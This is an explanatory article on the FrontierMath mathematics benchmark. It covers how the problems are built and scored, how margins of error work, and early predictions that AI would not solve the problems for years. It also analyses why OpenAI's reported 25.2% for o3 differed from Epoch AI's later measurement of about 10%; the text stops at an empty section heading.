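# How hard FrontierMath was said to be and how fast AI models solved it

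## What FrontierMath is and how it is scored

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test AI models and compare their scores. It consists of several hundred original mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI released the first version in November 2024 and has kept nearly all of the problems unpublished. The problems range from questions for a strong undergraduate to questions for a research mathematician, and each has a definite answer that a computer program can check.

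Epoch AI built FrontierMath because older mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to rank the best models. Those models were already scoring above 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the new benchmark in *FrontierMath* and reported that six leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved less than 2% of it.

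### Making a problem

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, including professors and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem had to be new, because a published one might be in a model's training text, and a correct answer would then prove little. Other mathematicians checked each submission for correctness and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports that, according to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, the difficulty rating has three parts: how much background knowledge the problem needs, how many hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and how many more hours the calculation would then take. Fields medallists who looked at some of the harder problems found them very difficult. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the set and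 owns them.

Mathematicians mostly produce proofs, and marking a proof takes an expert. Epoch AI avoids this by asking only for final answers, often a whole number and sometimes a matrix or a symbolic expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A script compares the submitted answer with the stored one but does not check the reasoning, so a model can get full credit for a correct answer reached by a bad argument, and it gets none if it reasons correctly until a slip in the last line.

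So contributors also had to make their problems "guessproof", which in Besiroglu and colleagues' definition means that anyone who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of hitting the answer. Against blind guessing the safeguard seems to have held. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes a check on ten problems that no model had solved: OpenAI's GPT-5 tried each of them another 100 times. With a 1% chance of a lucky hit, those 1,000 attempts would have produced about ten right answers. They produced none. (Epoch AI drew the ten from problems that had already survived many attempts, so the sample leans towards the hard to guess.)

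Informed guessing is harder to rule out, because a solver may spot a pattern or assume a convenient fact without proving it and still get the right number. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one FrontierMath contributor wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". That contributor had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint, but another, Daniel Litt, said he had not fully taken in the requirement.

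### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published a few problems with worked solutions. The easiest sample in its *FrontierMath problems* is to count the nonzero points, up to scaling, on the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. "Up to scaling" means that (x, y, z) and any nonzero multiple of it count as one point. This field has about 3.8 trillion elements, so checking every candidate point is hopeless.

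A short program can count the points over small fields, though. Over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements, the counts are 6, 26 and 126. Each count is one more than the size of the field, so a hasty solver would extend the pattern and answer 5¹⁸ + 1.

That answer is wrong. The Weil conjectures, which are proven theorems despite the name, give the count over the field with 5ⁿ elements as 5ⁿ + 1 minus the sum of the nth powers of certain complex numbers. This curve has six such numbers, each with absolute value √5, and the three small counts determine them. They are evenly spaced around a circle, at angles of 30, 90, 150, 210, 270 and 330 degrees. Their first, second and third powers all sum to zero, which is why the early counts look so regular. Their 18th powers don't cancel, because each equals −5⁹. The correct count is therefore 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376, which is 11,718,750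 more than the tempting guess.

Epoch AI gives this problem the lowest of five difficulty labels. The middle label is "medium", and the second-highest is "high-medium". A sample problem rated "high-medium" is about a polynomial of degree 19 with prescribed properties. Solving it involves permutation groups and a 1911 theorem of Burnside's, and the checking script receives only the polynomial's value at 19, a 25-digit whole number.

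### Tiers and versions

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. Tier 4 is a separate set of 50 harder problems, which Epoch AI completed in mid-2025. The labels are loose, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

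The mix of the first three tiers has also changed. Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems in the November 2024 version, and 20%, 40% and 40% in the February 2025 version. A shift of that size can change the same model's score. For example, a model that solves half of Tier 1, a quarter of Tier 2 and a tenth of Tier 3 would score 27.5% on the first mix and 24% on the second.

| Version | Problems | Public | Private |
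|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | 180 | – | – |
| 28 February 2025 | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| 1 July 2025, with Tier 4 | 350 (300 + 50) | 12 (10 + 2) | 338 (290 + 48) |
| 12 June 2026 (v2) | 338 (295 + 43) | 12 (10 + 2) | 326 (285 + 41) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and those for 2026 from its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI released the new version after finding errors in 42% of the old set. By coincidence, the old version has 338 private problems and the new one has 338 problems in total. Unless Epoch AI says otherwise, scores refer to the private problems, which are hidden from the public and most developers. Epoch AI discloses in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4.

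### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation begins when Epoch AI gives the model a text prompt containing the problem, the type of answer and the rules. The prompt also offers advice, such as making a plan first and checking the answer against the problem's conditions before submitting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes the full prompt.

The model can then write out its reasoning and run Python code as many times as the limits below allow. Each run starts from a blank state, can last up to 30 seconds and returns only what the program prints. The model can use libraries for numerical work, algebra and graph theory, but it cannot search the web. Everything it reads and writes counts towards a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Once the total reaches 660,000, the model must submit an answer in its next message. If it exceeds the limit without submitting,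 it receives no credit for that problem.

The model submits a Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input and returns the answer. For the curve problem, the function's body could be the single line `return 5**18 + 6*5**9 + 1`. The function has 30 seconds to run, so the model can't substitute a long brute-force search for a solution. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, which Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) calls all-or-nothing. The model's score is the percentage of problems it answered correctly.

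Models can also lose points because of technical failures. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3, 10 of the 290 problems failed to complete after at least 10 retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model scored 38%. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 ran into errors on 8 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and solved one problem, for a score of 2%.

A scaffold is the software around a model during a test, made up of the prompt, the tools and the token limits. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI increased the token budget in its scaffold tenfold. It found that GPT-5 scored 25% with the smaller budget and 29% with the larger one. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems, so those cases can't explain the whole gain. The rest may be luck, or the smaller budget may have led to shorter reasoning on other problems.

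Token budgets matter because they limit test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, rely heavily on test-time compute because they are language models trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini at its "high" setting, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's tests, says such gaps could arise because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different selection of problems, possibly the 180 from November 2024.

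A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single run. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N runs, so it never falls as N grows. If a model solves a problem with probability q in one run, it solves it at least once in N independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one run therefore has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 runs.

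GPT-5's pass@1 in Epoch AI's experiment was 29%, its pass@2 was 35% and its pass@32 was 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. If each blind guess had the stated 1% chance of being right, 32 guesses would include the correct answer more than a quarter of the time, so the actual chance must be far lower for these figures to be meaningful.

### The margin of error

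Suppose the scaffold, the version and the number of runs are all fixed. A score still depends partly on chance, because the problems are a sample of those that contributors might have written and because a model can solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. The usual gauge of this is the standard error. For a score p on n problems it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 10% on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/290), or about 1.8 percentage points. Epoch AI prints a rounded ±2% beside such a score. The customary 95% range, two standard errors either way, runs from about 6.5% to 13.5%.

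A model that solves 3 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4 scores 6.25%. The standard error is √(0.0625 × 0.9375/48) = 0.035, or 3.5 points, which is more than half the score. Subtracting two standard errors from the score gives a negative number, a sign that the formula is too crude for so few successes. The Wilson interval, a standard correction for small counts, runs from roughly 2% to 17%. A single problem is worth 2.1 points on the old Tier 4 and 2.4 points on the new one.

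A model can get the same score in two runs while solving different sets of problems, as GPT-5 Pro did on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports one run through the ordinary web app and another on Epoch AI's scaffold. Each run solved six problems, or 13%, and together they solved eight.

If two models attempt the same problems, counting the problems that one solved and the other missed is more informative than comparing their separate margins of error, because both models faced the same easy and hard questions. None of these calculations accounts for mistakes in the problems themselves. If a stored answer is wrong, the script rejects correct work every time, and the margin of error won't reflect that mistake, even with more runs.

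## The claim that the problems would resist AI for years

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, all six models tested scored close to zero. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2% after rounding, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o scored 1%, and xAI's Grok-2 Beta solved nothing. Savitsky (2024) reported in *'Brutal' math test raises the bar for AI*, for the journal Science, that the test used about 150 problems. One correct answer was worth about two-thirds of a percentage point, and the researchers warned against reading much into the ranking. They also found that not every correct answer came from mathematics, since a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess on one problem.

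Besiroglu and colleagues described the result as a substantial gap between AI and "the collective prowess of the mathematics community". This compares AI with mathematicians as a group, and no single mathematician knows all the fields that the problems cover. They gave no date by which AI would close the gap and said only that they expected the benchmark to become more valuable as models improved.

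The conditions of that first test were also much tighter than they are now. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that the models had ample thinking time, but Savitsky reported that each question got between 20 seconds and a minute. Within two days, Auguste Poiroux objected on the chat forum for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, that each model had one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens (*FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...*, 2024). OpenAI advised reserving at least 25,000 tokens for its o1 models, and Epoch AI's present limit is 1,000,000. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o reached the 10,000-token limit in more than 45% of their answers. Poiroux expected a higher limit to raise every score, and o1's most of all. He had not measured by how much, but "under 2%" is better read as a floor on what the models of 2024 could do than as their full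 ability.

### What Tao and Gowers said, and what they had seen

Epoch AI published the scores with comments from two winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Terence Tao called the problems extremely challenging. He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with a modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the questions he had looked at were not really in his area and he had no idea how to solve them. They seemed to him to be at a different level of difficulty from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

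The olympiad was a natural comparison that autumn because AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, had come close to gold-medal level on IMO problems. Gowers, whom Epoch AI quotes, said its abilities were well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. So he was rating FrontierMath as harder than problems on which AI had just surprised him.

Neither comment contains a date. People later quoted another sentence of Tao's as a prediction: "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." This sentence does not appear in Besiroglu and colleagues' announcement. The fullest version is in *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a freelance journalist's newsletter post from December 2024, where "they" refers to the hardest problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, quotes a shorter version and also applies it to Tier 3, the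 top tier of the original set.

That restriction fits what the two medallists had reviewed, which Besiroglu and colleagues described as "some of the research-level problems", a selection of the hardest ones. Live Science left out this qualification and presented Tao's comment as a review of "the problems" in general. In December, Jason Rute, a regular on the Lean forum, passed on a clarification from Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that the quotations concerned only the hardest tier, and that about a quarter of the set was at roughly IMO level and didn't require proofs.

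Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, drew the same contrast in the TIME article *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024). He said an extremely gifted high-school student could in theory solve the easiest quarter of the problems, while even the top experts might need several days for a problem in the hardest quarter.

A model that solved every problem in the two easier tiers and none in the hardest would have scored 75% on the original set without contradicting Tao's prediction. To score above 85%, a model would have to solve more than two-fifths of the hardest problems, which made up a quarter of the set. If "several years" means three or more, Tao was wrong only if AI could solve most of those hardest problems before late 2027.

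The FrontierMath paper thanks Tao for contributing several problems. He therefore knew better than most what solving the problems required, but this also means that the best-known endorsement of the set's difficulty came from someone who had helped make it.

### Hard for people

Discussion of the benchmark often treated three claims as one: that the problems are hard for people, that AI would not solve them soon, and that an AI that solved them could do mathematical research. One of these can be true while another is false. Chess is hard for people, but computers mastered it, and the programs that did so can only play chess.

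The claim that the problems are hard for people has the best support. Epoch AI estimated that a typical problem would take a specialist hours or days, and Savitsky reports that it asked contributors to "use every dirty trick you know" to make their problems brutal. But a problem can be hard in more than one way, as the mathematician Evan Chen, who helps to mark the IMO, explained in a blog post titled *FrontierMath* (2024).

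Chen listed three things that people who set olympiad problems usually want. The solution should need a new idea, the idea should be quick to carry out because contestants have only pencil and paper, and the problem should require no specialised theory to understand or solve. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, so a problem may rest on theory that few people know and may take a great deal of computing. Chen thought this reasonable, since an AI system can run code and has a large amount of reference material in its training data. Allowing computation also makes it possible to set serious problems with short answers, because the solver writes an algorithm where an olympiad contestant would write a proof.

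So a mathematician can find a FrontierMath problem hopeless just because it relies on theory from another field. Gowers's comment seems to be an example. His bafflement is good evidence that the problems are hard for a brilliant outsider, but weaker evidence about how hard the central idea is for someone who already knows the theory. Tao similarly exempted "a real domain expert in the area" from the difficulty.

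Epoch AI tested people in a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours, with internet access, to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, beat the average team but not the combined score of all the teams. If a team of four or five divided the questions among its members, each question would get 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time, far less than the hours or days that Epoch AI says the problems typically need. The contest is therefore a fair test of how quickly clever people can solve the problems, but not of what a specialist could do in a week.

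### Why AI might not solve them soon

The reasons for expecting slow progress come mostly from Epoch AI's interviews with Chen and the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds. The interviews were about mathematical research in general, but the reasons apply equally to FrontierMath's hardest problems.

Language models learn from text, and very little has been written about most research topics compared with calculus. Tao said that in many areas the relevant literature is about a dozen papers.

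Those papers also leave out most of the work. Mathematicians publish their best proofs of their best theorems, while their failed approaches, and the reasons they failed, stay in notebooks. Graduate students learn what the papers omit by trying bad ideas themselves and having a supervisor tell them what to change. Training on published papers gives a model thousands of finished arguments but very few of the failed attempts that led to them.

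Tao's observations of the models fit this account. He said they could suggest plausible strategies for a difficult problem but were very bad at working out what a failed strategy meant for the next attempt.

The curve problem described earlier gives an idea of what he meant. The tempting formula, the size of the field plus one, holds for every field up to 5⁵ elements. At 5⁶, it gives 15,626 points, but the curve has 16,376. A good student would treat the difference of 750 as a clue. It equals 6 × 5³, which suggests six numbers whose sixth powers no longer cancel, and a student who noticed this would be close to finding the right theory. A solver that only rejects the formula and guesses another makes no use of the clue.

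Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London similarly told Savitsky that the models needed a better sense of which mathematical moves are useful. He was translating researchers' proofs into machine-readable form, partly to provide training data. He thought AI was "a long way away" from being able to do the questions, but added that he had been wrong before.

Epoch AI included a reply to this in its write-up of the interviews. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to success more likely. The attempts contain wrong turns, and the successful ones often contain recoveries from them, so the method can produce some of the material that journals leave out. OpenAI had trained o1 this way, and Epoch AI wrote that the training helps models find and fix their mistakes and split complex problems into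 simpler ones.

The interviewees suggested other sources of data. AI developers could record mathematicians correcting their own errors while working with an AI. They could also have a model write a large number of formal proofs and keep those that a proof checker accepts, which is close to how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof.

Reinforcement learning addresses the complaint about missing failures more directly than the one about scarce papers. Practice can teach a model to test an idea and drop it, but it's less obvious that practice can teach a theory the model has barely seen. A graduate student can learn from the same dozen papers, though, so a model that reasoned well enough might need no more than that. Epoch AI left open whether any of these methods would be sufficient.

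The first FrontierMath scores did not settle whether the problems would resist AI for years either. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 1%, while the ordinary language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2%. This was weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because the difference was one or two problems and the token limit probably hurt o1-preview most. There was also slight evidence in its favor, since o1-preview did best when the researchers repeatedly ran the models on problems that at least one of them had solved. A confident forecast in either direction would have depended almost entirely on the forecaster's view of the training method.

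### What a high score would prove

Several people expected success on FrontierMath to have very large consequences. Buzzard told Savitsky that if a system could ace the set, "then it's game over for mathematicians". Ivan Eric, who opened the discussion on the Lean forum, compared a very high score to beating the top human players at Go. Besiroglu was careful not to present mathematics as the fundamental thing, but he told Pillay that he expected any system able to solve FrontierMath to get close, within a couple of years, to automating many other areas of science and engineering.

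Others doubted the connection from the start. In its account of the interviews, Epoch AI wrote that solving the benchmark's problems is not quite the same as constructing original proofs. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician on the Lean forum, wanted people to collect problems of a similar level whose answers are not numbers or formulas, so that solvers would have to convince the marker with a proof.

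Pillay quotes a response to the release from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company. Karpathy wrote that models could solve complex closed problems if someone set them out neatly in the prompt, but struggled to string together long sequences of work on their own. Every FrontierMath problem is closed in this sense, because someone has already chosen the question, made it precise and made sure it has an answer. If Karpathy was right, models could score highly on FrontierMath long before they could do research.

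This disagreement also affects the forecast. Anyone who believed that only something like a research mathematician could solve the problems had reason to expect a long wait, because AI research mathematicians seemed far off. For anyone who didn't believe this, doubts about automated research were very little help in predicting when the scores would rise.

### Dates and odds

The interviewees' dates were for AI automating mathematical research, not for AI solving FrontierMath. All four agreed that AI could in principle do mathematical research without people. Borcherds expected it to overtake humans in "about ten years or so". He reached that figure by ruling out the next year and treating it as almost certain within the next hundred. He gave little weight to colleagues who thought that AI would stop improving because it lacked real understanding, since strong chess players had told him the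 same about computers 20 or 30 years earlier and had been wrong.

Tao was more cautious. He did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years, and thought mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with it. He said full automation might be possible within a decade with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's forum, Nicholson (2026) recalls that in September 2024 Tao likened working with one of the company's models to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student".

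Together with his remark about FrontierMath, this makes two separate predictions: that AI would not solve the hardest problems for several years, and that unassisted research was more than three or four years away. A model that solved the whole benchmark in 2026 would disprove the first but not the second.

These claims did not reflect a general scepticism about AI. Borcherds thought that AI was already close to being able to translate much of human mathematics into formal, checkable proofs. Tao expected that within around five years he might explain a proof to an assistant program and have it formalise the proof, and he imagined researchers testing a million statements at once to see which were true. Glazer, who had led the making of the benchmark, made a looser prediction, telling Savitsky that he expected machines to solve it within his lifetime.

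Forecasters on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put numbers on the question. One market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, asked when a model would first reach 80% in a single run. These were the prices in mid-December 2024, with the running total added:

| Period | Chance of first reaching 80% | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
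| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 15% | 20% |
| 2027 | 22% | 42% |
| 2028 | 27% | 69% |
| 2029 | 19% | 88% |
| 2030 | 9% | 97% |
| 2031–2035 | 2% | 99% |

The traders' middle estimate was 2028, about four years after the release and close to Tao's "several years". But they considered an early solution much more likely than his "at least" suggested, and they saw almost no chance that the benchmark would last into the 2030s. A similar market, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, stood at 29% in the same month.

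The most optimistic of these forecasts was 58%, in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* (2024). This seems inconsistent with the table, where the easier target of 80% has only a 42% chance by the same deadline. The rules differed somewhat, since the 85% market did not limit computing or require a single run. The 58% price also dates from after 20 December 2024, when traders had heard about a much higher score. The 80% market also had only 31 traders. The prices are good evidence that informed people disagreed about the speed of progress, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

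The optimists could point to earlier benchmarks. Pillay notes that AI took five years to surpass people on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that began in 2010. It took about one year on GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, and less than two on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement. A forecaster who extended that pattern without considering the mathematics would have expected FrontierMath to last a year or two. The argument that it would last longer depended on research mathematics being different in kind from anything the earlier tests had measured.

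On 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's release, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on it. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the result "far better than our team expected so soon after release". *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he had expected that level of performance to take more than a year.

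## What o3's 25% score in December 2024 measured

OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2% in a livestream. The previous best was about 2%. Mark Chen, then the company's senior vice-president of research, qualified the score during the announcement, saying that "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%."

Outsiders could not check the score because they could neither read the problems nor use the model. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noted during the stream that only safety researchers would get early access to the new models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a smaller model, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January and o3 shortly after. OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025, and people argued about its score for almost four months before then.

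### Two bars

OpenAI's chart showed two bars for o3, in different shades of blue. The light one reached 25.2%. The dark one was much shorter and had no number. People estimated by eye that it showed 7% or 8%, and Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI later wrote that it was at most 10%. OpenAI did not say what the shades meant.

The best clue comes from OpenAI's other charts. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter post from the day of the announcement, says that in OpenAI's o1 charts, the solid part of each bar showed the accuracy of a single run and the shaded part showed a majority vote among 64 runs. In a majority vote, the model submits its most common answer across the runs. This is stricter than pass@N because a correct answer doesn't count unless it wins the vote. An update to the LessWrong post *o3* states that the 25.2% was not a pass@N score, which is consistent with a majority vote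 but doesn't prove that OpenAI used one.

Voting could in principle account for the whole difference between the bars. Suppose o3 could solve only a quarter of the problems, and got each of those right in one run out of three. Its average score in a single run would be about 8%. In 64 runs at one of the solvable problems, the correct answer would come up about 21 times. Wrong answers to a FrontierMath problem are often large numbers that differ from one attempt to the next, so few of them would come up more than once or twice. The correct answer would win nearly every vote on these problems, and the score would be about 25%.

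Voting fails when many runs make the same mistake. In the curve problem described earlier, the tempting wrong answer is 5¹⁸ + 1. If half of a model's runs gave that answer and a third gave the correct one, voting would almost always select the wrong answer, and adding more runs would make that even more likely.

Second Thoughts guessed that the dark bar stood for 6 attempts per problem and the light bar for 1,000. Those numbers resemble the settings for ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test on which OpenAI also presented results that day. On that test, o3 produced 6 samples per task in one configuration and 1,024 in the other. Interconnects calculated that each sample in the larger configuration ran to about 55,000 tokens, for a total of roughly 57 million tokens per puzzle. A commenter on *o3* noted that if the same numbers applied to FrontierMath, then on problems o3 solved with 1,024 samples but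 not with 6, it must have found the correct answer in only a small share of its runs, though still more often than any one wrong answer.

OpenAI has not published the number of runs, how it chose among the answers, the token limit, the tools o3 could use or the list of problems. The score of 25.2% does not match a single run on the 180 problems in Epoch AI's November 2024 version, where 45 correct answers would make 25.0% and 46 would make 25.6%. OpenAI therefore either averaged several runs or used a slightly different set of problems.

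If the dark bar shows a single run, it is the fairer one to compare with the older models, which each had one attempt per problem. That comparison gives about a fourfold improvement instead of a twelvefold one. It still favours o3, because the older models had to stop at 10,000 tokens and o3 very probably did not.

### The first reactions

Kevin Buzzard, who in November had thought AI was far from solving the questions, was shocked by the score. Two days after the announcement, he published a sceptical assessment on his blog. David Matolcsi, who won a silver medal at the IMO as a student, recalls in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that he was "really freaked out". The next day he asked Glazer for his opinion. Glazer said that he was shocked too, and that because of the 25% score he expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win gold.

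Glazer knew how many of the FrontierMath problems were comparatively easy, but he still took o3's score as a sign of gold-medal olympiad performance. His reaction is therefore better evidence of a real surprise than the reactions of people who had only seen the Fields medallists' comments.

His forecast did not hold for publicly available models. After o3-mini was released, Matolcsi tried it at its "high" setting and couldn't get it to solve a single recent IMO problem. On Hungarian school competitions, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. He suspected the main reason was that these competitions ask for proofs, while FrontierMath asks for answers. He had also used the ordinary chat interface with a few tries per problem, which involves far less compute than "aggressive test-time compute settings". Glazer replied in March 2025, agreeing that no publicly accessible way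 of running the model would easily solve IMO problems.

### The news about the easier problems

About a quarter of the problems were at IMO or undergraduate level, and Tao and Gowers had commented only on the hardest ones, but these facts became widely known only after the announcement.

The correction spread unevenly. Interconnects quoted both medallists on 20 December and added a note the same day saying that their comments were about the hardest parts of the benchmark. *o3* described the set as "really hard math problems", and a footnote added later says that "most of them are not as hard as I thought". Readers who saw only the first versions had reason to think the model had solved a quarter of the problems that Tao expected to remain unsolved by AI for years.

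Second Thoughts quotes Glazer as saying that, of the problems he and his colleagues had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. So although a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, the easiest tier, o3 probably didn't get its 25% by solving all of those and no others.

Glazer was describing models in general, and o3's high-scoring run may have differed. If it had the same pattern, a score of 25.2% breaks down as follows:

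| Tier | Share of the set | Points contributed to the score | Share of the tier solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.1 | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.6 | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 10% |

By this estimate, o3 failed most of the easy problems and solved about one in ten of the hardest. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, relied on heuristic shortcuts rather than real understanding. The announcement therefore did not contradict Tao's prediction about the hardest problems. Gowers's remark that the questions looked harder than IMO problems also still held for the ones he had seen, but it was no reason to be amazed when a model solved a Tier 1 problem.

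But the mixture can't explain the jump from 2%, because the older models were tested on much the same mixture. A model that scored 2% in November had solved at most 8% of Tier 1, the easy quarter of the benchmark, even if all its correct answers came from there.

### What later tests found

OpenAI (2025) published a second surprising score when it released o3-mini on 31 January. With high reasoning effort and a prompt to use Python, the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including more than 28% of Tier 3 problems. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. The chart on the same page showed far lower scores without tools, and Epoch AI also measured a far lower score, 11%, on the public model.

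o3 came next. OpenAI (2025) gave no FrontierMath score in the text that announced its release in April. Epoch AI published its own measurement two days later, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model had scored close to 10%, behind both o3-mini and the new o4-mini.

| Date | Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, preview | OpenAI | Light bar, "aggressive" compute | 25.2% |
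| December 2024 | o3, preview | OpenAI | Dark bar, unexplained | About 7–8% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python, first attempt | Over 32% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, eight attempts | 20% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, one attempt | 10% or less |
| By March 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Python, 290 problems | 11% |
| April 2025 | o3, released | Epoch AI | Python, 290 problems | About 10% |
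| April 2025 | o4-mini | Epoch AI | Python, 290 problems | 15–19% |

All of these scores predate the correction of June 2026, so some of the stored answers were wrong.

The order of o3-mini and o3 in Epoch AI's results means little, because a difference of one percentage point on 290 problems is well within the margin of error. But the 15-point gap between OpenAI's 25.2% and Epoch AI's 10% is too large to be chance. If OpenAI used about 180 problems, the standard error is 3.2 points for its score and 1.8 for Epoch AI's. The standard error of the difference is then √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points, and the gap is about four times that.

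Epoch AI said such gaps could come from differences in the scaffold, the compute or the choice of problems. Another possible reason emerged in April, when OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it had released was not the version it had tested in December.

### How much the change of problems could explain

Of the possible explanations, only the difference in problem sets can be bounded by arithmetic. The calculation requires assuming that OpenAI used the 180 problems from November 2024 and that Epoch AI kept all of them when it added 120 more in February 2025.

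A score of 25.2% on the old set is about 45 problems. If the released o3 solved the same 45 and none of the 120 new problems, and all 45 were among the 290 that Epoch AI scored, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had removed ten problems from the scored set to publish them. If all ten came from the old set and o3 had solved every one, its score would fall to 35/290, or 12.1%.

At most, then, the change of problems could lower the score from 25.2% to about 12%. Chance could explain the remaining gap to 10%, but this estimate rests on very unrealistic assumptions, since the ten published problems include some hard ones and the 120 new ones must have included some easy ones.

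A more sensible estimate uses the tier mix. Going from 180 problems split 25/50/25 to 300 split 20/40/40 means adding about 15 problems in Tier 1, 30 in Tier 2 and 75 in Tier 3. At the solve rates estimated above, o3 would solve 6, 7.5 and 7.5 of these, or 21 in all. Adding the original 45 gives 66 out of 300, or 22%. The change of problems would then explain about 3 of the 15 missing points.

The change in problem set explains even less of the gap for o3-mini. OpenAI's 32% is about 58 problems out of 180. The first worst case gives 58/290, or 20%, and removing ten published problems lowers that to 16.6%, still about three standard errors above Epoch AI's 11%. The sensible estimate barely changes from 32%, because OpenAI reported nearly the same success rate on Tier 3 as on the whole set. In the old mix, a 28% success rate on Tier 3 contributes 7 of the 32 points, and the two easier tiers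 contribute 25. The new mix has four-fifths as much of each easier tier, so those tiers contribute 20 points, and Tier 3 contributes 0.4 × 28, or 11.2, for a total of 31.2%.

That flat pattern is itself hard to square with Epoch AI's results. In its own tests Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at the medium setting, did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI's set-up seems to have helped most on the hard problems. (OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, and Epoch AI was still finalising a held-out set after the o3 result.)

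### Scaffold and tools

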